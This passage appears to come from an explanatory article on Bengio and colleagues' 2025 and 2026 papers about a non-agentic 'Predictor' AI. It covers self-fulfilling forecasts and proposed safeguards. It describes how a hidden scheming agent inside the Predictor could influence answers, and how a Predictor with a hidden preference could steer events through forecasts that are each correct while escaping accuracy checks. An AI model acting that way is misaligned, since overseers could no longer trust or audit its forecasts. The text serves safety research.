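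The more worrying possibility is that an agent inside the Predictor could also influence its answers to factual questions. The 2025 paper argues that the preference for short theories works against this. Ten extra bits for a hidden agenda would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is seen, and planning a deception would use up computing capacity that the network needs for prediction. But a theory that gives the data more than 1,024 times the probability outweighs that penalty, and theories of human affairs often need to include agents to predict well. The length penalty therefore discourages hidden agendas that don't improve prediction, but does less against a realistic model of a schemer that comes to influence the answers. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely on the Predictor's explanations, which it must give as statements whose probabilities people can check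 against one another. They acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose somebody asks the Predictor whether a bank will fail. If it published a probability of 90 per cent, savers would rush to withdraw their money and the bank would fail nine times in ten. If it published 5 per cent, they would stay calm and the bank would fail one time in twenty. Both forecasts would be correct, so accuracy does not determine the answer, and a system with a hidden preference could choose between them.

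The 2025 paper suggests asking for the probability on the assumption that nobody sees the answer. This works for the bank but can make forecasts useless to the people who read them. Suppose a road has an 80 per cent chance of a traffic jam if nobody gives a warning, and every 10 points in the published forecast lower that chance by 7 points by keeping drivers away. A forecast of 80 per cent would leave the real chance at 24 per cent.

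The 2026 paper instead requires the published forecast to be correct after people have reacted to it. For the road, only a forecast of about 47 per cent qualifies. For the bank, both forecasts do, and the software around the Predictor chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. That software chooses a forecast for its consequences, so a small part of the system has a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the rule is explicit and can be audited.

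They also ask whether a Predictor could steer events by itself through a series of such forecasts. In their example, a point starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent. A Predictor with a hidden preference for +5 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the point was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct.

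A formal version of consequence-invariance excludes this Predictor. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so the forecast of a step to the right from any position must equal the forecast of a step to the left from its mirror image. At 0 the forecast must therefore be 50 per cent, but the steering Predictor forecasts 75 per cent. A Predictor that steered the point back to 0 from both sides would still satisfy the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process to obey the symmetry, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break it by making uneven mistakes. They say that even this weaker requirement is difficult to certify from a system's outward behaviour.
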